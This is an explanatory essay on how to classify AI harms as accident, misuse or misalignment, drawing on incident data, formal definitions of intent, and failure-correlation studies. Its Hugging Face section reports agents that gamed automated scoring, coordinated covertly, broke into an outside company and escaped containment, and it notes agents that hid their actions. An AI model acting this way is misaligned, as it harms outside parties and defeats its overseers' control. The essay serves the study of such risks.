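In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from recorded incidents instead of future dangers. She draws on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses, and sorts them into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional.

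Intentional harm comes from AI designed to do harm, from users who misuse a harmless system, and from attackers who tamper with one. Unintentional harm can come from an AI failure, such as a face-recognition error that leads to an arrest. It can also come from a failure of human oversight. In one British case, voice-recognition software flagged 97 percent of the recordings of an English test as suspicious, and the human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. A system can also work as designed but do damage because it doesn't suit its setting, which Hoffmann calls *integration harm*. Chicago's police installed microphones that detect gunfire, and the alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, which slowed their response to emergency calls from the public.

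Hoffmann considers only the intentions of people. Her scheme therefore includes the malicious developer whom Shah and colleagues leave out, but it has no separate category for an AI system that knowingly works against its developer. Such a case would presumably count as an AI failure. Because Hoffmann allows an incident to have several mechanisms, her scheme also describes some road accidents more fully than theirs. For example, the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg was both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight.

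In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, far more than to any other mechanism, and most of the harm was unintentional. This is evidence that accidents deserve attention, but the sample comes from news reports, which over-represent striking stories. Hoffmann also counted harm as unintentional unless she had evidence to the contrary. She writes that "intentionality is a spectrum", with negligence and reckless disregard between a freak accident and a deliberate attack, and that outsiders rarely see the internal decisions that would show where a company belongs on it.

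In GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that analysts have concentrated on misuse and accidents and neglected the competitive environments in which people develop and use AI. For example, AI might destabilise nuclear deterrence even if nobody misuses it and no system fails. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a *structural perspective* that analysts can apply to any harm, whereas Shah and colleagues treat structural risks as a separate group of harms. An analyst who applied the structural perspective to the Uber case would consider more than the operator's phone. They would also ask why a company would put one person in a test car instead of two, and whether its competitors had the same reasons to do so.

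### When does a machine intend something?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using only a model of causes and effects and a score for each outcome. Roughly, an agent that takes an action intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. The definition does not assume a mind, though engineers often avoid saying that software "intends" anything because the word suggests one.

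The definition explains why people typically judge two versions of the trolley problem differently. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The bystander would pull the lever even if it made no difference to whether the man died, so he doesn't intend the man's death. In the second, the side track loops back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the trolley were going to hit the man and stop anyway, the bystander would have no reason to pull the lever, so he intends to hit the man. He knows in both versions that the man will die, but people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible when the track loops back.

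Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the definition. Suppose an agent chose action *a* over an alternative *a′*. In the simplest case, it intended outcome *o* if

expected score of *a* ≤ expected score of *a′*, with *o* guaranteed

Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome *o* if an alternative action would have left it just as well off, had that action also brought about *o*. One of the paper's examples is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect it. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire to get the money, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows it will burn.

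An agent may have several reasons that are sufficient only together, so the full definition allows a set of outcomes, but only the smallest set that makes the alternative as good. Without this limit, a woman who gives to charity to help people and reduce her taxes would also intend to receive the charity's newsletter. Ward and colleagues also corrected a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's more detailed definition. A video app that maximises viewing time does best when a user falls asleep with the app running, and under that earlier definition the app would intend this result even though it can't make anybody fall asleep. Under the new definition, an agent can intend only what it can influence, according to its own model.

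### Three ways to cause a death

We can clearly see the difference between ignorance, indifference and intention by applying Ward and colleagues' test to three systems that each killed someone or harmed their health.

The first is the driverless car from the second section. Its model leaves out the woman trapped underneath and assigns a penalty of 5 to stopping and 1 to pulling over. Even if stopping were guaranteed to injure her too, those penalties would stay the same and the car would still pull over. The car doesn't intend the injury, so under the definitions of Shah and colleagues this would most naturally be classed as a mistake, at least if the car lacked the information it needed.

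The hospital's ambulance software is different because it forecasts deaths accurately. Suppose one schedule uses 100 litres of fuel a day with a forecast of three deaths a month, and another uses 120 litres with a forecast of one. The software picks the first. It would do so even if the second were also guaranteed to lead to three deaths, because the second would still use 20 litres more. The software therefore intends to save fuel but not to cause the deaths, which are unintended harm under a framework based on intent. But it had the forecast, its objective was faulty, and its makers never wanted anyone to die, so under Shah and colleagues' definition the deaths are "knowing" harm and the software is misaligned.

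A hypothetical program controls intensive-care equipment and gets a point for every bed that is free at midnight. It turns down a patient's oxygen, the patient dies, and the bed becomes free. If the patient were certain to die with the oxygen left alone, leaving it alone would earn the same point. The program therefore intends the death as a means to an empty bed. It doesn't need to hate the patient, and its objective doesn't mention killing.

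A program might not need a concept of death to endanger a patient. Its model could contain only a link between the oxygen setting and the bed, learned from records in which a low setting often came before an empty bed. It would then intend to empty the bed. Ward and colleagues describe a similar case in which a man on his way to murder his uncle loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He doesn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he doesn't know who it is. A program whose model doesn't connect the empty bed with the patient's death wouldn't intend the death either, but it would keep turning down the oxygen.

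Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its model contains a chain of causes from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its score. The car's model doesn't include injuries, so nothing in it connects the car's decision to an injury. The ambulance software's model does connect its decisions to deaths, but deaths have no effect on its score. These are the two gaps in step 2 of the argument in the first section, where a system's risk model or its objective leaves out some harm to people. A system with either gap will always be judged free of harmful intent, no matter how many people it kills.

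"No intent" therefore covers both ignorance and indifference, which need different fixes. Better information could help with the car, but not with the ambulance software. Lawyers also recognise a broader kind of intent that includes almost certain side effects, which might cover some of the ambulance deaths.

### Blame without intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a second quantity that does separate ignorance from indifference. They measure how blameworthy an action is for an outcome by how much more likely the outcome was than under an alternative, with a reduction if the alternative would have been more costly. Let δ be the increase in probability that the agent itself would calculate, C the extra cost of the alternative, and N a number larger than the cost of any available action. If the alternative is the more costly of the two, then

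degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − C) ÷ N

If there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them gives. Suppose a patient has a 3 percent chance of dying under the schedule that saves fuel and a 1 percent chance under the other, so δ is 0.02. If the safer schedule costs £200 more and N is £1,000, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.02 × 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.016. Whoever chooses N is judging how far cost can excuse a death, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. For the car whose model contains no trapped person, δ is zero, so the blameworthiness is also zero.

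It is doubtful that a program can deserve blame, and Roff would blame the engineers instead. The same formula works for people. Hospital managers who saw the forecasts and kept the software would have the same δ of 0.02. Engineers who never thought of a trapped person would score zero, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner excuse an agent for what it didn't believe only if its beliefs were reasonable, so engineers who should have thought of one could still deserve blame.

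### Reading intentions from behaviour

Nobody can simply look up the objective of a large neural network, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. By this test, the CoinRun agent in the last section was not running to get the coin, since it kept to its route when researchers moved the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route, so by the same test it was aiming to collect the coin.

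Ward and colleagues tried the same method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that the model had been trying to get the user to seek help.

The method can also mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal implies that the model had been translating in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made the model recognise what the text was about, or shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. An experimenter who changes the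 prompt to guarantee an outcome may also change other things. The test also assumes that the system adapts sensibly to new situations, which the cars in the third section failed to do.

The table compares what an investigator would look for under each account of harm.

| Account | Cause | Evidence | Warning signs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person who wants to do harm | Instructions, account records, the person's plans | Requests for help with an attack; attempts to get round safeguards | Harm that no user wanted |
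| Misalignment | A harmful reason inside the system or its training | The system's forecasts and reasoning; changes in behaviour when an outcome is guaranteed | Cheating on tests; different behaviour when nobody is watching | Facts that the system never had |
| Mistake | Missing information or skill | Sensor logs; forecasts set beside results | Near misses; unfamiliar conditions; unstable classifications | Harm that the system forecast and ignored |
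| Integration harm | A working system in an unsuitable setting | Conditions before and after its introduction | Complaints from staff or the public; slower services | Malfunctions; malicious users |
| Structural risk | Competition and other pressures on many parties | Budgets, deadlines, comparisons between companies | Several companies dropping the same precaution | The faulty part in a particular crash |

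An investigator who used only one row could misread the evidence. A search for malicious users of the ambulance software would find none, and its sensor logs and forecasts would show no errors. The fault is that the forecast deaths don't affect which schedule the software chooses, and an investigator would find this only by checking whether changing that forecast ever changed the schedule.

### Should the categories go?

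Several researchers think that dividing AI harm into accident, misuse and misalignment does more damage than good. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger mainly objects that people treat accident and misuse as the only possibilities. He argues that "accident" suggests harm nobody could have foreseen, which understates developers' responsibility, and that "misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world, which almost nobody does. He expects most of the danger to come from somewhat selfish people who accept a risk to everybody else for a large benefit to themselves, and he compares this with climate change.

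In the discussion below the post, Rob Bensinger replies that the underlying distinction is natural even if the words are poor. When an AI system does something terrible, its developers either intended it or didn't. If somebody builds an AI system in order to become dictator and loses control of it, Bensinger would also count that as an accident, because the would-be dictator's wishes no longer affect what happens. Krueger asks whether "intend" means that the developers sought the outcome or merely that they could predict it, and says that a known side effect is not an accident.

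The garage fire suggests an answer to Krueger's question. If "intended" means "sought", Bensinger's line is fairly clear, and the hospital's managers are on the unintended side of it even if they read the forecasts every morning. But the line doesn't show how much blame they deserve. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind plan, makes a related point in the same discussion. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can suggest that no particular person or company did anything wrong. So the word "accident" needn't excuse anyone, though it evidently sounds like an excuse to some readers.

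Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, calls a bad outcome misuse when the people involved wanted it, misalignment when the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident when it came about through error. Grace describes a case that seems to fit all three. Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will save his struggling company. He suspects that if everybody buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. Centuries later, the systems have spent all available resources on businesses that succeed in name only, and the future is worthless. Bob chose the outcome knowingly, the AI systems valued it, and legislators arguably erred in leaving the decision to people like him. Grace concludes that it makes little sense to trace the result to one party's values, because it needed both Bob and the AI.

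Under the formal test, Bob doesn't intend the takeover, because he would still buy an AI system to save his company even if the systems were certain to take over whatever he did. Like the ambulance software, he can forecast the harm but gives it almost no weight. That makes "misuse" a poor description of what he did. But Grace's main point still holds, because removing either Bob's indifference or the AI's strange goals would have prevented the outcome, and someone looking for a single culprit would find only one of these causes.

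Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become more independent, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to carry out a task on its own. Its behaviour may then look just like that of a system that decided to do the same thing by itself. The protections also overlap, since a company that monitors its users for malicious requests needs much of the same equipment to monitor its AI. Ngo would instead speak of *misaligned coalitions*, groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, and he thinks defenders usually needn't know who is in charge of one.

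Ngo's proposal may work well against attempts to seize power, but such a coalition still has an aim. The driverless car and the ambulance software don't aim to seize power, so the proposal would leave accidents without a category unless people kept one for them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

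The investigators concluded that the agents had not set out to attack Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get around their test's automated scoring, and many of them believed that their tasks were impossible. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the tasks were impossible, and describes the attack as part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring. The Decoder's earlier *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* said that the agents broke in to steal solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a good test result rather than to damage the company.

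On this evidence, misuse is the wrong label, since nobody told the agents to attack an outside company. Mistake doesn't fit well either, because the agents worked on the problem for days rather than producing a short series of outputs, and they discussed what they were doing. Misalignment, as Shah and colleagues define it, is the closest match, because a test that rewards a score gives a system a reason to cheat. In Hoffmann's scheme the break-in would probably be an AI failure, although the agents showed great skill and it's hard to infer their goals from the word "failure". Bensinger would call it an accident, because OpenAI didn't intend it.

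Under the formal test, the agents probably intended the break-in as a means, since they would have had little reason to break in if they could have learned as much about the scoring without it. They probably did not intend to harm Hugging Face, because a guarantee that the company would be harmed anyway would not have helped their scores. In that respect, they resemble the ambulance software more than an enemy. But this is an inference from what the agents wrote, and no published experiment has rerun them with the outcome guaranteed.

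The inference also depends on AI, because nobody could have read all the material in the time available. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They noticed no lies in its analysis but, as Mother Jones reports, weren't confident they would have detected any. The finding about the agents' aims is therefore plausible but less certain than the account of the Cruise collision, where engineers could compare the software's decisions with camera images and wheel speeds.

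Some agents wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the group, and at least one agreed to an experiment that would make its own attempt at the test fail in order to help the group beat the scoring. Whatever such words mean when a language model produces them, these agents did not need to protect their own runs to do something dangerous.

Krueger's objection partly applies here too. According to Shivam, agents began leaving one another notes during training runs in May and found a way onto the internet by the end of that month. OpenAI took the compromised service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack anybody, but by then it had reason to think they might not stay contained.

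Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat. The Decoder reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 cases at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of these agents tried to hide what they had done. An agent that does this is hard to describe as ignorant, but it may still be indifferent to whoever gets hurt. To find out, METR wants outside investigators to have access to the training data and be able to run the models involved. They could then repeat a test with the answer already supplied, or with an honest way to pass, and see whether the agents still broke out.

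## Are the worst failures more likely to come from accident or intent?

Most of the harm in Hoffmann's sample of AI incidents was unintentional, but that doesn't establish whether the most severe harm would be too. Shah and colleagues rank an AI system's mistakes below misuse and misalignment as a source of severe harm, mainly because no adversary is trying to cause the mistakes.

Test results that limit the risk of accidents may not limit the risk from an adversary. Suppose a system never fails in 100,000 trials under realistic conditions. Engineers can then be 95 percent confident that it would fail in no more than about 3 uses in 100,000. This estimate holds only if future situations arise much as they did in the trials, but an attacker who finds one input that makes the system fail can use it every time.

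Shah and colleagues name four protections against mistakes: making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, adding "shields" that check that an action is safe, and releasing systems in stages. They also assume that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly, so developers can find their wrong assumptions before a much stronger system arrives.

The history of other technologies broadly fits their view. The collapse of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975, one of the deadliest engineering failures on record, killed tens of thousands of people, or more than 200,000 by the highest estimates. The Second World War, by comparison, killed more than 50 million.

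A good test record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because it can show that failures are rare without showing that the rarest ones are mild. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 would still mean 30 failures a day.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a mistake. Most people would call it an accident if software with a badly chosen objective, like the hospital's ambulance scheduler, caused a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues would class it as misalignment, so their judgement is not quite a claim that intent is more dangerous than accident.

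### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known reason to doubt that testing and careful engineering are enough. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because they combine two properties. *Interactive complexity* means the parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. *Tight coupling* means each step follows so quickly from the last, with so little slack, that people have no time to work out what is wrong. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can usually fix a problem before it spreads, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

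Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open. The indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water kept escaping, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. The danger came from the combination of fairly ordinary faults.

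Engineers can't test every combination of parts. Testing 1,000 parts one at a time takes 1,000 tests, but testing every pair takes about 500,000, and every group of three about 166 million. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

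Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disagreed with Perrow's pessimism. In the 1980s they studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran complex and dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. These *high-reliability organisations* put safety ahead of output, trained constantly and had several people watch the same operation. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing if the deck looked unsafe. People reported their own errors because they didn't expect to be punished. On this view, a good organisation can make up for a system that is hard to understand.

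The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found more support for Perrow. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. The faulty alarm is the kind of interaction Perrow described, though the officer's intervention is what the Berkeley researchers would have hoped for.

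AI companies will find the high-reliability model hard to copy. Carrier crews practise for years on ships that change slowly, while AI developers may replace a model within months. Perrow's theory also doesn't apply equally to every use of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that anyone who applies it to a particular AI system has to show which interactions would cause the trouble. An AI agent that switches power lines in seconds is much more tightly coupled to the world than a chatbot that drafts letters, if somebody reads each letter before posting it. The theory is also better at explaining why accidents happen than how large they become. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, caused no immediate deaths.

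### When every copy fails at once

Backup systems are a traditional way to keep one fault from becoming a disaster, but they help only if they don't share the fault. Suppose ten controllers each look after one part of a power grid, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is

0.001¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

which is so small that it would almost certainly never happen in the lifetime of the universe. Now suppose the ten are copies of one program, and their only flaw is one that they share and that the same conditions trigger in all of them. The chance that all ten fail is then 0.001, or about once in three years.

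| On a given day | Ten independent controllers | Ten copies with one common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that at least one fails | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻³⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The copies could all fail together and take down the whole grid, but over a typical year they would most likely have no failures, while the independent controllers would have three or four minor ones. A regulator who counted incidents might therefore consider the copies safer.

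Even a small shared flaw can account for almost all of the risk that every controller fails together. If 1 percent of each controller's failures come from a flaw that all ten share, the chance that all ten fail together is about 0.00001, which is 10²⁵ times the figure for independent controllers. Adding ten more controllers with the same flaw would barely change that chance.

Machines that share a flaw all fail at once only if something triggers it in all of them at the same time. The recalled Cruise cars all had the same flaw, but each would have needed its own accident to trigger it. A power cut or a faulty software update can reach thousands of machines in the same minute. Sienicki and Sienicki add that separate safeguards may also fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or information. What each safeguard depends on is therefore a better guide to safety than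 how many safeguards there are.

### Do AI models fail consistently?

Copies of a language model don't always fail alike, because their answers contain some randomness. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random in this sense. The study came out of a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. It used a standard formula from statistics:

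error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average when it repeats the same task. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same errors every time, to 1, when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in error-incoherence. Suppose each answers 90 percent of a test correctly. The first model always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, with the same wrong answers, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second gives one particular wrong answer to every question in 10 percent of its attempts. Under the squared-error version of the measure, its error on each question is 0.2, with 0.02 from bias and 0.18 from variance. Its error-incoherence is the share from variance,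 or 0.9. Asking the second model several times and taking the most common answer would remove most of its errors, but doing the same with the first model would remove none.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming tasks, and questions about safety topics such as self-preservation. They collected at least 30 attempts at each task because, in a check on one model, the averages settled at about that number. For the multiple-choice knowledge tests, they varied both the worked examples in the prompt and the random sampling.

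The clearest result is that, in every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this. Models do think longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong, but the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, yet the errors in the longer half were substantially more inconsistent. The researchers did not establish why.

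Letting models reason for longer through a setting chosen in advance slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more chance to correct themselves. This reduction was much smaller than the increase that came with unplanned long reasoning.

The results for model size are mixed. The researchers sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model spent on them, then compared models of different sizes. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Gemma3 models showed a similar pattern on that test, but Llama3 models did not. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

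In a more artificial experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as the models learning the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

They also report an earlier survey in which one group ranked 60 AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey is weak evidence about how AI systems will fail, because only 11 people took part and they ranked by impression.

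In a summary on Anthropic's website, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They did the research in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models that work on longer tasks. The finding about length may therefore matter more now, but it needs to be tested on those models.

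If the conclusion holds, it is partly good news for the ten controllers. Inconsistent errors resemble independent failures, so a second attempt or a backup can catch many of them. Hägele and colleagues showed this with o4-mini by averaging up to 32 answers to each question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They add that averaging is often impractical for real-world actions, because people can't reset the world and try again. They also cite research suggesting that as models get larger, they increasingly make the same errors, even when different companies built them. A backup from another supplier may therefore be less independent than expected.

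The comparison with industrial accidents is also too simple, because many of the accidents in the third section came from systematic errors. MCAS, for example, would have pushed the nose down on any flight with the same false reading. The study associates such consistent errors, or bias, with misalignment, but they can also cause accidents in a system with no harmful aim, such as MCAS.

Hägele and colleagues partly allow for this by dividing bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. They believe their tasks had hardly any of the second gap, since the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is easy to specify. They worry that where designers choose a poor objective, the second gap would come to dominate the error as models improve. The study therefore provides little evidence about systems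 like the ambulance software, whose objective leaves out the harm.

### The dispute over "coherence"

The study drew sharp criticism, including a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, which objects first to how the study measures incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes hardly any errors, but more than 99.9 percent of its error is variance, so it would count as extremely incoherent even though it could pursue a goal very effectively. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing.

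If the model in the earlier example gives one particular wrong answer to each question with probability *e*, its error-incoherence is 1 − *e*. Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent makes errors a hundred times rarer but raises error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.999. Error-incoherence describes the errors that remain, so judging how dangerous a system is also requires knowing the error rate and the damage each error does.

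The post also distinguishes inability from wrong aims. A small model that fails to imitate the step-by-step program has a large bias because it can't do the task, not because it has a different goal. That bias shrinks as models grow, but this doesn't show that a capable model would be unlikely to have a harmful goal. The post adds that the paper more or less assumes that systems don't deliberately hide their goals. A system that did might answer test questions consistently and correctly, so its test errors would not reveal its hidden goals.

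The post argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Gemma3 on one test, error-incoherence fell with size for four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only for the hardest. The results support this complaint about emphasis. The post does not challenge the finding about longer reasoning, and says the paper could honestly have reported such a result.

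Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Only a tiny share of the ways a complex system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal, so they don't expect AI to do this without considerable effort. The post counters with a passage in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 points out that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems. Training produced those anyway, and developers are also putting considerable effort into models that can stick to a long task, so rarity alone is a poor guide to what they will build.

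One of the study's authors replied below the post and agreed with some of the criticism. The author said that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for the safety of very advanced AI. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", although its abstract still describes larger models as "more incoherent" in several settings.

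Inconsistent failures may also have several causes that a single number can't distinguish. Suppose an AI agent makes a dangerous choice when shutting down a pump for maintenance while a worker is inside the pipe. The agent may have received a warning about the worker but lost track of it during hours of other work. It may never have received the warning because it didn't check the maintenance log. Or it may have known about the worker when it made the decision and given that too little weight. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the warning just before the decision and by prompting the agent to look for hazards. If it still made the dangerous choice, the fault would probably lie in how it weighed the worker's safety. Each cause needs a different repair, and only the third resembles the indifference of the ambulance software.

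### What an unintended catastrophe would require

An inconsistent failure can kill people, but it would take much more than inconsistency to threaten humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki examine three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and the lasting loss of people's influence over their own future. A sudden disaster would lead to one of these only if it spread widely, got past the safeguards and left no way to recover, and each of those steps needs its own evidence.

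They write the probability of reaching such an outcome through a catastrophe as

P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. They add a separate term for outcomes that arrive gradually, without any catastrophe. They don't estimate either number.

The chance of a permanent catastrophe depends heavily on whether the steps leading to it are connected, as some invented figures show. Suppose AI systems cause ten serious failures a year. One in 100 spreads far beyond its origin, one in 100 of those gets past every barrier and becomes a catastrophe for civilisation, and one in 1,000 such catastrophes is permanent. The yearly rate of permanent catastrophes is then 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001, or one in a million. But the weakness that starts a disaster can also disable the protections against it, for example if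 the software that failed also runs the networks that engineers need for repairs. If that raises each of the last two chances to one in ten, the yearly rate becomes one in 1,000.

Failures spread between systems that depend on each other. Communications need electricity, and hospitals, banking and food deliveries need both. A communications failure can delay repair crews, which prolongs the failure. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society can still have equipment and expertise but lose the ability to organise them. They stress that such a chain can stop at any point if independent suppliers, backup networks or emergency procedures still work in the crisis.

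Recovery is the hardest step for an accident to prevent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. It also cites an argument that a permanent collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. A disaster that killed 99.9 percent of people would leave about eight million survivors, many of them probably in remote places that depended least on the systems that failed. To cause extinction, an accident would have to reach all of them or make the Earth uninhabitable.

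In the "death ray" analogy from the fourth section, a slight error in a powerful system's aim would destroy the world. Sienicki and Sienicki give a condition under which the damage stays small. Suppose a system's score for a plan is always within 2 points of the plan's true value. The plan with the highest score can then be at most 4 points worse than the best one, because the best plan's score might be 2 points too low and the chosen plan's score 2 points too high. This holds however powerful the system is. But the error has to be small for every plan the system could choose, and the true value has to include everything that matters. Engineers usually know the error only for plans they have tried, and a stronger search may find an untested plan with an excellent score and a disastrous result.

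*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI might lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill. One category covers unintended deaths, and the other four cover killing intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI systems. The categories are meant to cover every case, so the larger number of intentional ones doesn't show whether accident or intent is more likely.

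The unintentional scenario takes years and doesn't start with a malfunction. Robots become common, gain legal rights and eventually do almost all paid work. They also become the main consumers and most of the voters. In more and more regions, solar panels and machinery earn more than farms, and pollution that is harmless to machines builds up. Robots kill some violent protesters, treating them as pests, but most people starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

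Shah and colleagues would probably call this a structural risk, so their confidence about mistakes doesn't extend to it. A slow disaster also gives people many chances to respond, so the scenario requires them to keep giving up economic and political power until they can no longer protect their food supply. Critch and Tsimerman present it as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast.

One of the scenarios that Critch and Tsimerman class as intentional also resembles an accident. States program fleets of armed drones to strike back whenever somebody crosses a fixed line. One counterattack crosses another line and triggers the next, and the resulting war kills almost everyone. Critch and Tsimerman count these deaths as intentional because they stem from an intent to kill somebody, even if nobody wanted to kill everybody. At Volk Field, too, people had built the weapons to kill, and a wiring fault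 nearly sent them into the air. In cases like these, people create the destructive power on purpose and an accident sets it off, so intent and accident are both causes.

### Threats that adapt

A purposeful threat is harder to stop than an accident because it can respond to what the defenders do. Suppose five independent barriers each stop a dangerous event 90 percent of the time. An accident gets through only if all five happen to fail at once, which takes 100,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which barrier stopped him, and can reuse every trick that worked, needs about ten attempts per barrier, or 50 in all. He has this advantage only if he can keep trying. If the defenders catch him after his first failure, he has little chance of getting through.

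Accidents also tend to leave useful warnings. After a near miss, engineers can repair the fault without an opponent trying to get around the repair. An attacker may hide failed attempts and change methods once the defenders learn of them. In an extinction scenario, a hostile person or system might deliberately look for survivors, including people in remote places who could escape the effects of an accident such as a power grid failure.

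Yet something can adapt without hostility, or even a mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at 50 to 100 million, and says that the Black Death killed a third of Europe's people. Diseases can do so much damage because they copy themselves, and the variants that best evade people's defences spread furthest. Ordinary industrial accidents don't copy themselves or adapt, which is one reason their record may be a poor guide to software that can do both.

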